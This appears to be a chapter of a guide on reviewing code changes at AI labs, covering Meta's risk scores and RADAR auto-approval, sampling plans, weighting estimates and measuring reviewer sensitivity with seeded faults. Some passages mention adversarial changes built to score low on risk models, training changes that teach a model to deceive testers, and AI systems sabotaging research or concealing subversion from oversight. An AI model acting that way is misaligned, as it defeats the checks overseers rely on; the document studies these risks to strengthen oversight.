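If the invented lab reviews 250 changes at random, it has a 5% chance of reading any particular bad change. It can raise that chance without adding reviewers if it can predict which changes are more likely to be bad. A risk score is that prediction expressed as a number, usually produced by a model. The most detailed public evidence on risk scores comes from Meta, which developed one to manage its software releases and now also uses it to decide which code changes nobody needs to read.

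### How a score learns from past incidents

Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts whether a code change will cause a production incident, meaning a severe fault that affects users. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a pull request.) Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, explain how the company built it:

1. After every incident, specialists look for the cause. If it was a code change, they record which one.
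2. The researchers collected 855,282 changes from one part of the company, dating from January 2022 to May 2023. Of these, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused an incident.
3. They trained several models to tell the harmful changes from the rest. A model could be right 99.8% of the time by calling everything safe, so they rebalanced the training data to five harmless changes for each harmful one.
4. They tested the models on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents.

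The version then in use was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a change. The researchers chose about a dozen facts from nearly 100 candidates.

| Type of fact | Examples |
|---|---|
| The edit | Lines changed relative to the size of the file; number of files; whether it creates new ones |
| The files | Complexity; programming language; how many people have edited them; whether a critical service uses them |
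| Past incidents | Whether an earlier change to the same file or folder caused one |
| The author | Whether they created the file; how many changes they have merged before |

This formula does not use the code itself. It can flag a change that only adds a comment because the file was involved in an earlier incident, and it can miss a coding pattern that has often caused incidents. The researchers therefore also trained a language model on the labelled changes. The model takes the title, the author's test plan and the edited lines as input, then predicts a single character, 1 for an incident or 0 for none. The probability it assigns to 1 is the risk score.

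| Changes flagged | Incidents caught at random | By the formula | By the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model also worked on code from another part of Meta, where the 10% of changes it rated riskiest included 39.4% of the incidents. But it had to be trained on incident data to perform this well. Without that training, and with only a simple classifier fitted to its output, the same model caught 22.6% of incidents in its riskiest 10%, fewer than the formula. These models were small by today's standards, so a current one might judge risk better without special training.

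*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon Prime Video, found that the number of lines added or deleted predicts risk poorly and that the structural complexity of the code predicts it much better. Neither measure would help much with a change to a setting such as the learning rate, and many training changes are closer to configuration than to ordinary code. Meta (2025) reports that configuration changes are another large cause of its incidents, and that its models for scoring them are at an earlier stage than those for code.

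### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule for acting on a risk score is a threshold. Meta has blocked the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix faults, and up to 50% at busy times such as Black Friday. Developers whose changes are blocked can rework them, wait, or ask a manager for an exception. These partial blocks replaced complete freezes. Meta reports that during one event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on its products. A rule can also have several levels. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers.

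Meta's thresholds are percentiles, which fix the amount of review work but not the level of risk. If every agent at the invented lab introduced twice as many faults, reviewing the riskiest 5% of changes would still mean 250 reviews, and the other 95% would contain twice as many faults as before. A threshold on the predicted probability of harm would send more changes to reviewers when predicted risk rose, but the lab has no spare reviewers. It will probably have to use percentiles and measure the fault rate separately.

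Even above a strict threshold, most changes are harmless. In Abreu and colleagues' test, only about one in 140 of the riskiest 10% of changes was harmful. Developers soon distrust warnings that are nearly always wrong, so Meta has tried to show which lines caused the high score. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the two blocks of code that most influenced the model. The highlights covered about 26% of the changed lines and included the lines behind the outage in 54% of cases, so a reviewer who read only the highlighted code would have missed the cause nearly half the time.

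Meta has also tested in a randomised trial whether flagging risky changes improves review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned an extra reviewer to about half of them. Change authors who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval saw a warning, which they could override. Reviewers left 6% more comments, change authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Total processing time rose by less than half a percent.

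The trial is good evidence that people behave differently when a score flags a change, but weaker evidence that the code became safer, because people can rework a change until its score drops without removing the danger. The paper reports no incident figures, although a large fall in incidents would probably have been visible: at the rates in Abreu and colleagues' data, each half of the trial would have included about 70 harmful changes.

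### RADAR, Meta's automatic approval system

Meta's newer system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), uses the score for the opposite purpose, to find changes that can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which first sorts changes by source.

| Source | What Meta checks first | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that apply a fixed edit across the codebase | People approve the program once | None |
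| Programs that use a language model to write each edit | Staff vet the program's set-up | Usually lowest 20% |
| RACER, an AI agent that follows preset instructions called runbooks | The runbook's record over the past 60 days | Lowest 20%, or lowest 50% for trusted runbooks |
| Employees | Role, experience and responsibility for the code | Lowest 5% |

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. It must also have merged enough changes to make its record meaningful, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes that it can merge through RADAR. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas.

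A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a runbook makes few changes. At ten changes a day, a runbook that causes incidents at Meta's usual rate of about two per thousand changes would have a 30% chance of completing the 60 days without an incident.

If the source and the score both qualify, an AI reviewer reads the change. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, adding tests or fixing formatting, and for warning signs, such as logic errors and security holes. It approves a change only if every part is of a safe kind and it rates its own confidence at eight out of ten or higher. If it finds even one warning sign, the change goes to a person. Approved changes from bots then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. An employee whose change qualifies can merge it immediately and have it reviewed later, and if the change also meets stricter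 criteria, nobody has to review it.

Each part of Meta can set its own limits. One has effectively stopped using the score for changes from bots and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 a day. Meta moved a main score threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so that the safer half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter, after which the approval rate was 60%. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a library many developers use to train AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers through GreenLight, an open-source system based on RADAR.

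### Is RADAR as safe as human review?

Developers revert RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes cause incidents a fiftieth as often. This shows that RADAR is good at picking out low-risk changes, but not that those changes are as safe without human review as they would have been with it.

Selection alone could explain much of the difference. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the lowest-scoring half of changes caused 11.5% of incidents, so their incident rate was about an eighth of the rate in the other half. RADAR often sets a stricter limit than half, excludes sensitive code and favours edits that don't affect how a program behaves. Even if its AI reviewer approved every change it received, RADAR's changes would cause far fewer incidents than the rest.

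The evidence on the looser threshold is even weaker. Adams and colleagues say that moving the threshold to the 50th percentile did not reduce safety, but their revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 changes together, without comparing the periods before and after the move. They also acknowledge that other parts of the system were changing at the time.

Experts examined every RADAR incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is a judgement in hindsight by the company's own staff, but it supports Meta's case by suggesting that human review adds little for changes this simple.

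A randomised trial that sent half of the qualifying changes to people would settle the question, but it would have to be huge. If Meta's other changes cause incidents at about two per thousand, RADAR's rate is roughly one in 25,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, each group would need more than half a million changes, and people would have to review every change in one group. A trial that measured reverts could presumably be much smaller. Meta could also have people review a random sample of a few hundred changes that RADAR approves and count the faults.

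Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's reduction about 77%. If they meant 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%, which is still large.

### Three ways to split 250 reviews

Suppose the invented lab has a risk score whose top 10% contains 60% of harmful changes. Adams and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate what Meta's score is meant to achieve, but Meta's published measurements are nearer 40%. The lab still has 100 faulty changes among its 5,000 each week. So 60 of them are among the 500 highest-scoring changes, where the fault rate is 12%, and 40 are among the other 4,500, where it is 0.9%. As before, assume for now that reviewers recognise every fault they read.

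Reviewing the **highest scores first** catches the most faults this week. A review in the high-score group has a 12% chance of finding a fault, against 0.9% elsewhere, so all 250 reviews should go there. Reviewers would read changes containing about 30 of the 100 faults. This assumes that the score ranks changes correctly, that each change has only one chance to be caught, and that all faults are equally harmful. If some faults are more harmful than others, the lab should rank changes by expected harm prevented, as in the break-even rule, instead of by probability alone.

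**Neyman allocation**, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the best way to measure the fault rate. Some groups of changes are harder to measure than others. If nearly every change in a group is sound, a small sample gives a fairly precise answer, whereas a mixed group needs more reviews. For a group of N changes with fault rate p, the variance of the estimated number of faults is roughly N² × p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of reviews. The total variance is lowest when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to

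N × √(p(1 − p)).

This comes to about 162 for the high-score group and 422 for the low-score group, so they should get 69 and 181 reviews. The low-score group gets most of the reviews because it is nine times as large. The lab needs rough fault rates for this calculation, which it can estimate from earlier weeks.

**The square-root rule** comes from airport security. William Press, a computer scientist and biologist, asked how often guards should pull aside each passenger for extra screening if some are more likely than others to be terrorists. *Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings* (2009) explains that if a passenger is 16 times as likely as the average passenger to be a terrorist, guards should screen that passenger only four times as often.

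The reasoning is short, and Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* gives a clear version. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the offender, and qᵢ the chance that guards screen person i on each visit. If i is the offender, it takes 1/qᵢ visits on average for guards to screen them. Averaging over everyone who could be the offender gives

p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N.

A small increase in qᵢ reduces this average at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². When the total amount of screening is fixed, the average is lowest when that rate is the same for everyone, so qᵢ must be proportional to √pᵢ. Screening in direct proportion to pᵢ is no better than ignoring the probabilities, because guards keep screening the same innocent people.

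Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* assumes that there is one offender, that the probabilities are accurate, that the offender keeps returning, and that nobody remembers whom they have already cleared. Meng's *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012) objects that a terrorist with a bomb needs to get through only once. The aim should then be to minimise the chance of escape on that one visit, and the best way to do so is to screen the people with the highest probabilities. In Meng's example, with 880 passengers and enough staff to screen 220, the offender escapes 75% of the time under random screening, 34% under the square-root rule and 15% if guards screen the likeliest people first. Meng also points out that Press's formula can give some people a screening probability above one, and corrects this by always screening them.

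A training change usually enters a run once, so Meng's argument applies to it. Press's square-root rule is better suited to finding a bad source, such as an agent or data supplier that submits work every week, if the lab can wait. Even then, Meng shows that when people make a large but limited number of visits, the plan least likely to miss the offender every time is close to random sampling. The square-root rule eventually does worse than random sampling because it screens the least suspicious people too rarely.

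The two situations also lead to opposite advice about changes that are hard to judge. If reviewers recognise a bad change of type i with probability sᵢ, a lab with one chance should favour changes with a high pᵢ × sᵢ, because reviewing those is most likely to catch the bad change. In the repeated search, the lab must eventually recognise the bad change wherever it is, so qᵢ should be proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), which gives harder cases more reviews.

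The table compares these plans with a simple random sample and with a compromise that puts 200 reviews in the high-score group and 50 in the rest. The last column gives the standard error of the lab's weekly estimate of the number of faults, which is actually 100.

| Plan | Reviews of high scores | Reviews of other changes | Faults read | Chance of review for a low-score change | Error in estimated faults |
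|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 25 | about 225 | 5 | 5% | ±43 |
| Highest first | 250 | 0 | 30 | 0% | No estimate |
| Neyman | 69 | 181 | 10 | 4.0% | ±36 |
| Square root | 72 | 178 | 10 | 3.9% | ±36 |
| Compromise | 200 | 50 | 24 | 1.1% | ±60 |

Neyman allocation and the square-root rule give almost the same answer because √(p(1 − p)) is close to √p when faults are rare. With either one, the lab misses most of the extra faults that the score could have helped it catch.

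For faults like those in the past, the compromise is attractive. Reviewers read 200 of the 500 high-score changes, or 40%, and 50 of the other 4,500, or 1.1%. The chance that they read a typical harmful change is

0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.011 ≈ 24%,

almost five times the 5% from random sampling. At 80% reviewer sensitivity, they would recognise about 20%. If the score were only as good as Meta's 2024 model, with 42% of harmful changes in the top tenth, reviewers would still read about 18%. But a bad change with a low score now has only a 1.1% chance of review, less than a quarter of what it had before.

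### Recovering the true fault rate

Once reviews favour high scores, the lab can't use the fault rate among reviewed changes as an estimate of the rate among all changes. Under the compromise, reviewers find about 24 faults in 250 reviews, a rate of nearly 10%, when the true rate is 2%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Each fault that reviewers find counts as one divided by the chance that the lab had of selecting it. A fault in the high-score group, with a 40% chance, counts as 2.5 faults. A fault in the rest, with a 1.1% chance, counts as 90. In an average week the reviewers find 24 faults in the first group and 0.44 in the second, so the estimate is

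24 × 2.5 + 0.44 × 90 = 60 + 40 = 100.

The method works because each fault adds 1 to the estimate on average. A fault with selection chance π adds 1/π when it is selected and nothing when it isn't, which averages to π × 1/π = 1. This holds however good or bad the score is, because the score affects only the chance of selection, which the lab knows. If reviewers recognise only a share s of the faults they read, the lab also divides the estimate by s.

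The lab must record every change's selection chance before it draws the sample, and no chance can be zero. If the lab reviewed only the 200 highest-scoring changes in the top group of 500, the other 300 would have no chance of review, and no weighting could make up for leaving them out. It should draw the 200 at random from the 500, or reserve a few reviews for the lower-scoring changes. A change that the lab always reviews, such as one in its critical harm class, has a selection chance of one and counts once.

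The estimate is right on average but varies widely from week to week. In 64% of weeks, reviewers find no faults in the 50 low-score changes they inspect, and the estimate is about 60. In 29% of weeks they find one, and the estimate rises to about 150. Averaging over 12 weeks reduces the typical error from 60 faults to about 17, so a quarterly figure is much more useful than a weekly one. If the lab mainly wants to know quickly whether its agents are getting worse, it should move some reviews back to the low-score group.

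### Why low scores still need random reviews

The 50 reviews of low-score changes give the lab a way to learn if the score is wrong. They find less than one fault every two weeks, while the same number of reviews in the high-score group would find six a week.

Suppose the lab dropped those 50 reviews. The low-score group might contain 40 faults, as the lab believes, or 400. Reviewers would read the same high-score changes and find the same faults in either case, so the lab could not learn which number was right, however long they continued.

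Retraining the score on the faults reviewers find would make the problem worse. Because reviewers would inspect only high-scoring changes, the lab would have no recorded faults from the low-score group. The new model would learn that low-scoring changes are safe and score them even lower. The score would then look increasingly accurate in the lab's own records.

Meta is partly protected from this because engineers notice outages even when nobody reviewed the change that caused them. If a low-score change brings down a service, they trace the cause and the mistake enters the risk model's training data. An AI lab has the same protection against changes that crash a training run, but not against a dataset that makes a model slightly less honest.

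The lab therefore needs a random floor, a minimum chance of human review for every change, whatever its score. In the compromise plan the floor is 1.1%, and reviewers catch about 5.6 fewer faults a week than they would by reviewing only high scores. To check the score, the lab could count the faults found in the low-score group over four weeks, or 200 reviews. Reviewers should find about two if the score is working and the group's fault rate is still 0.9%, and about eight if the rate has risen to 4%. An alarm set at five or more faults would detect that rise about 90% of the time and give a false alarm less than 4% of the time.

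The low-score changes reviewed under the floor have to be picked at random. If reviewers pick the ones that interest them, the lab no longer knows each change's chance of being picked, and the kinds that interest nobody go unchecked.

A floor this low does little to catch an individual dangerous change, since reviewers would read only about one in 90 of those with low scores on average. But the lab can use the floor to detect when the score is failing across many changes, and then stop relying on it.

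### Harms that have not happened yet

A risk score trained on past incidents is based on the features that preceded them. Meta had almost 2,000 examples of changes that caused outages. An AI lab may have no confirmed example of a change that taught a model to deceive its testers, in which case it can't train a score to predict such changes.

Meta's score might be low for such a change. For example, an agent might edit three lines of a reward function in a simple file that has never been involved in an incident, after already merging thousands of other changes. All of these facts would probably lower the score. The version that reads code might not help either, because Meta trained it to predict outages, and a low score is correct for a change that won't cause one.

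The author's history is an especially poor guide when the author is an AI agent. Meta's formula treats a long record as a sign that a person knows the code. An agent can build a long record in a week, and an upgrade to the agent makes that record outdated.

A sensible choice for one kind of harm can also be wrong for another. Liu and colleagues give test files a weight of zero when highlighting risky code, because tests rarely cause outages. At an AI lab, some test files are evaluation code that belongs in the critical class. RADAR is more careful and automatically excludes runbooks with "test" in their names.

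The lab can calculate when a risk score helps reviewers catch harms the score wasn't trained on. Under the compromise plan, if a share h of dangerous changes falls in the top tenth of scores, reviewers read a dangerous change with probability 0.40h + 0.011(1 − h). This equals the 5% from random sampling when h is 10%, which is the average result if the score is unrelated to the new danger. A score that is even slightly informative about the danger raises the probability. But if dangerous changes tend to look safer than average, reviewers are less likely to read them than under random sampling. That could happen by accident, as with the reward function, or because an adversary designs a change to score low.

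The lab shouldn't let a low score exempt a change from review if the change could cause a severe harm that has never happened. The harm classes described earlier work better for these changes because people can put every reward function for a flagship model in the critical class without waiting for one to go wrong. The lab can then use the score to order its review of the remaining changes. It can also ask a current language model whether a change might teach deception, which requires no record of past incidents. But the lab won't know how often the answers are right unless it plants some harmful changes and checks which ones the model finds.

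## Measuring how often reviewers catch a bad change

Most earlier calculations assume that a reviewer who opens a bad change always recognises it. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the bad changes they open, a random 5% sample catches a particular bad change 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6). A lab chooses its sampling fraction, but it can learn its reviewers' sensitivity, the share of bad changes they recognise, only by testing them.

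### What missed faults do to the guarantees

The table compares the invented lab's guarantees with perfect reviewers and with reviewers who recognise 60% of bad changes.

| With 250 random reviews a week, unless stated | Perfect reviewers | 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a single bad change | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of catching at least one of ten | 40% | 26% |
| Bad changes that 250 clean reviews can't rule out, at 95% confidence | 58 | 98 |
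| Chance that the plan allowing five faults accepts a week with 3% faulty | 23% | 70% |
| Chance of catching a bad critical change when people read all of them | 100% | 60% |

A lab that knows its reviewers' sensitivity can correct some of this. If it lowers the number of faults it allows from five to three, it accepts only 34% of weeks with 3% faulty changes, and still accepts 93% of weeks with 1%. No setting can restore the guarantee for a single dangerous change, because reviewers who read all 5,000 changes would still miss it 40% of the time.

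The limit on average outgoing quality no longer holds, because full inspection doesn't remove every fault from a rejected lot. If 10% of incoming changes were faulty, the lab would reject nearly every week's lot and read every change in it, but 4% of the changes it let through would still be faulty, which is above the 1.2% limit.

### When reviewers reject good changes

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that a reviewer calls a sound change bad. If a share p of changes is bad and sensitivity is s, reviewers flag a share

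a = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Collins, Case and Bennett worked out in 1973 how missed faults and false alarms distort factory sampling plans. Suppose 2% of the lab's changes are faulty, and reviewers flag 60% of the faulty changes (their sensitivity) and 1% of the sound ones (their false-alarm rate). They then flag about 2.2% of all changes, made up of 1.2% that are faulty and 0.98% that are sound. This total is close to the true fault rate only because the false alarms happen to roughly offset the missed faults, and nearly half of the flagged changes are sound. A lab that has measured its reviewers' sensitivity, s, and false-alarm rate, f, can calculate the true fault rate, p, from the fraction of changes flagged, a, using p = (a − f)/(s − f).

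False alarms can hold up good work. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the plan that allows five faults would reject 38% of weeks that contained no faults. The separate rule for dangerous changes, which stops the run after a single finding, is even more sensitive to false alarms. If reviewers wrongly called one sound change in 200 dangerous, they would stop 71% of harmless runs. The run should therefore pause while someone else quickly confirms the finding, before the lab rejects the lot.

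Wrongly rejecting sound changes also makes reviews more expensive. In the earlier break-even example, a $300 review saved $360 when 3% of changes were faulty. But if reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound changes and each rejection wastes $2,000 of work, the average cost of a review rises to about $397, which is more than it saves.

### Why people miss rare things

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly in visual search, where people decide whether a picture contains a particular object. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss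 rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell them from other objects, but it led people to require much more evidence before answering "present". This shift was about 1.8 standard deviations, though the true shift may be smaller because the smaller studies reported the largest effects. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

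Attention also affects how often people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

These findings may not carry over fully to training changes. A searcher looks for a known shape for a few seconds, while a code reviewer may spend two hours working out whether an unfamiliar reward function has a loophole. Caruso and colleagues also found a smaller effect when people weren't told after each picture whether they had been right, and code reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. On the other hand, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of pictures in most of the experiments, while perhaps one in 260,000 of the invented lab's changes is dangerous. The lab shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch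 60% of the ordinary faults they see every week would also catch 60% of dangerous changes.

Risk scores could cause a similar problem in the lab, because faults are much rarer among low-score changes. A reviewer who knows that a change scored low may read it less carefully. Each fault found in that group counts as 90 in the weekly estimate, so each one missed lowers the estimate by 90. The lab should probably hide the scores until reviewers have given their verdicts.

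### What studies of code and research review show

In the best-known study of review speed, from 2006, SmartBear, which sells review software, analysed about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. It recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, because larger and faster reviews found fewer defects per line. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share of them reviewers caught. The larger changes may also have had fewer defects per line to begin with.

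More recent work suggests other reasons why agent-written code is hard to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, most of them at one company. Some had trouble reviewing what the agents wrote and treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In a training change, passing tests can't be relied on to reveal a fault in the tests themselves or in a reward function that no test covers. Relying on tests may also help explain why reviewers of public AI code now leave so few comments.

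The strongest experiment on AI assistance tested a related skill, checking published research. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 teams, usually of three researchers, to work without AI, use ChatGPT as an assistant, or have ChatGPT do the work under minimal supervision. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social-science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims.

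| Average per team | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the teams without AI but found fewer than half as many major errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance, and AI use did not measurably increase false alarms.

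The events in 2024 used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current models read code far better, so the AI-led result is out of date. The assisted result may stay valid longer if it arose because people with an assistant look less closely themselves, but the trial doesn't establish the cause. Participants also weren't rewarded for finding errors, and they were checking finished papers, not proposals from an agent they work with every day.

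Experts may disagree about whether some training changes are bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a model. On the initial scores, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement with researchers outside the pair reached 68%, but only for judgments in which the scorer reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

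Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with strong confidence and a clear gap in scores, and estimated human agreement on those at 77%. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%. Comparing the humans a different way gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

Two researchers can disagree with each other more often than either is wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and the researchers err independently. If each is right with probability r, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so 53% agreement implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% implies 80%. Choosing between two proposals is a harder and vaguer task than finding a bug. But deciding whether a new reward function will have bad side effects is closer to the task in *TASTE* than to debugging, so a lab should expect reviewers to have lower sensitivity to bad reward functions than to bugs.

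AI reviewers need the same scrutiny. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measures how well AI auditors check code, results and data that models produced, and presents its findings mainly as a guide to how far people should trust such auditors. A respectable overall score can hide a failure to catch risky cases. In a small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge matched one author's safety labels in 72% of 54 cases, below the 80% it would have scored by always answering "no risk", and recognised none of the 11 risky cases.

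### Planting known faults

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is with seeded faults, known bad changes that the lab deliberately puts in the review queue. Waiting for natural faults takes too long. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that if 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defective items, so missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

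Many countries already require airport screening software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes. Screeners learn immediately when they have caught one, and in the United States, those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

A lab could run a similar test as follows:

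1. A small team collects faults from past incidents and late discoveries, and adapts them to the current code.
2. For each seed, the team writes down what a reviewer must notice. Asking for clearer variable names doesn't count as finding a broken reward function.
3. The seeds enter the ordinary queue in the usual format, and reviewers don't know which changes they are.
4. An automatic block stops every seed from merging, whatever the verdict.
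5. After the verdict, the team tells the reviewer about the seed and records the result.

Suppose reviewers catch 22 of 40 seeded bad changes. Their estimated sensitivity is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 69%. If they inspect a random 5% of all changes, they have about a 2.8% chance of catching a particular bad change, with a plausible range of 2.0% to 3.5%. Narrowing the sensitivity interval to five points either side would take about 380 seeded changes.

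If the lab planted four seeds a week, it would take ten weeks to plant 40, and the seeds would take up 1.6% of its reviews. To measure false alarms, senior staff can re-examine the changes that reviewers rejected and count how many were sound.

Seeds may also make reviewers better at catching faults. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays for a letter that appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 displays with feedback, in which the letter appeared much more often, raised detection in the original displays without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%. The benefit seems to come from people expecting more targets. Four seeds a week would raise the number of faults in the lab's random reviews from the usual five to nine, so if the lab stopped planting seeds, its reviewers' sensitivity could fall below the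 measured figure.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every picture makes the low-prevalence effect worse, probably because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. So reviewers should hear about the seeds they caught or missed, but they don't need confirmation after each correct approval.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend using planted errors to test people who oversee AI agents, and suggest that someone who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They would also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start optimising for the measure. A reviewer whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would learn to tell them from real ones. Reporting results by team,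 and keeping them out of performance reviews, would reduce both problems.

### Seeds cover only the faults someone thought of

An average over all seeds can hide a kind of fault that reviewers usually miss. Suppose half of the 40 seeds were data-loading bugs, of which reviewers found 18, and half were flawed reward functions, of which they found four. The total is still 22, but sensitivity is about 90% for the bugs and 20% for the reward functions. With only 20 seeds of each kind, the intervals are wide (70% to 97% and 8% to 42%), but they don't overlap. The lab should report sensitivity separately for each kind of fault, starting with those that could do the most harm.

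Seeded faults measure how often reviewers catch only the kinds of fault that were planted, however many seeds are used. Faults copied from past incidents are probably easier to see than those still hidden, because somebody eventually noticed them. Seeded faults must also be recognisable to a person reading the change, so they leave out harm that no reader could see.

Seeding might even direct reviewers' attention to the wrong place. Becker and colleagues had people search for two kinds of target at once. The 67 people who saw only one kind planted got better at detecting that kind but not the other. In a later experiment, one kind made up 80% of the planted targets, and eye tracking showed that people looked first at objects resembling that kind. The lab should therefore vary its seeds and regularly ask people outside the review team to invent new ones.

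### Estimating misses from two reviewers

Capture-recapture estimates sensitivity from real faults. Ecologists use it to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For faults, two reviewers read the same changes separately. If A finds 30 faults, B finds 24 and both find 18 of the same ones, then A found 18 of B's 24, which suggests that A's sensitivity is 75%. In the same way, B's is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The estimated total is

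30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together they found 36, so about four remain.

This calculation assumes that A's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether B found it. In practice, some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 faults, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 50 on average, so true sensitivity is 50%. Both find about 41 of the same faults, almost all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 61 faults and a sensitivity of 82%. The calculation also leaves out faults that neither reviewer could recognise.

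The overlap is also inflated when reviewers read each other's comments or when both are AIs built on the same model. If one reviewer specialises in data and the other in code, the overlap is too low and the formula overstates the number of faults. Inflated overlap is the more common error and makes reviewers look better than they are, so a lab should treat the result as an upper estimate of sensitivity.

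The method also takes a lot of reviewing time when faults are rare. At a 2% fault rate, a sample containing 40 faults would have 2,000 changes, and reading each change twice would take the invented lab 16 weeks. In the high-score group, where 12% of changes are faulty, a sample with 40 faults would take about 670 reviews, or less than three weeks, but the result would apply only to that group.

A lab can measure how often its reviewers agree without using known faults, but agreement is very weak evidence of sensitivity when nearly everything is sound. In Jarmak's extreme example, two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. Two reviewers in *DelegationBench* (2026) judged 200 actions by AI agents and agreed on 95.5% of them, yet one marked eight actions incorrect and the other marked none. Their kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement,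 was only 0.17. The two had interpreted "correct" differently, and *DelegationBench* does not rely on their labels.

### Metrics for a lab's oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how AI changes AI research, four of which directly concern review.

| Metric | What the lab records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of sabotage attempts that oversight catches when a model has instructions to sabotage a copy of the research environment | The copy may be unrealistic, and the test doesn't show how often models would try this unprompted |
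| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI-generated outputs with defects, by level of human review, and how long each defect took to find | Later checks may miss defects too |
| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Successful concealment leaves no record |
| Time allocation | The share of researchers' time that goes to reviewing AI output and other tasks | Time spent doesn't show quality |

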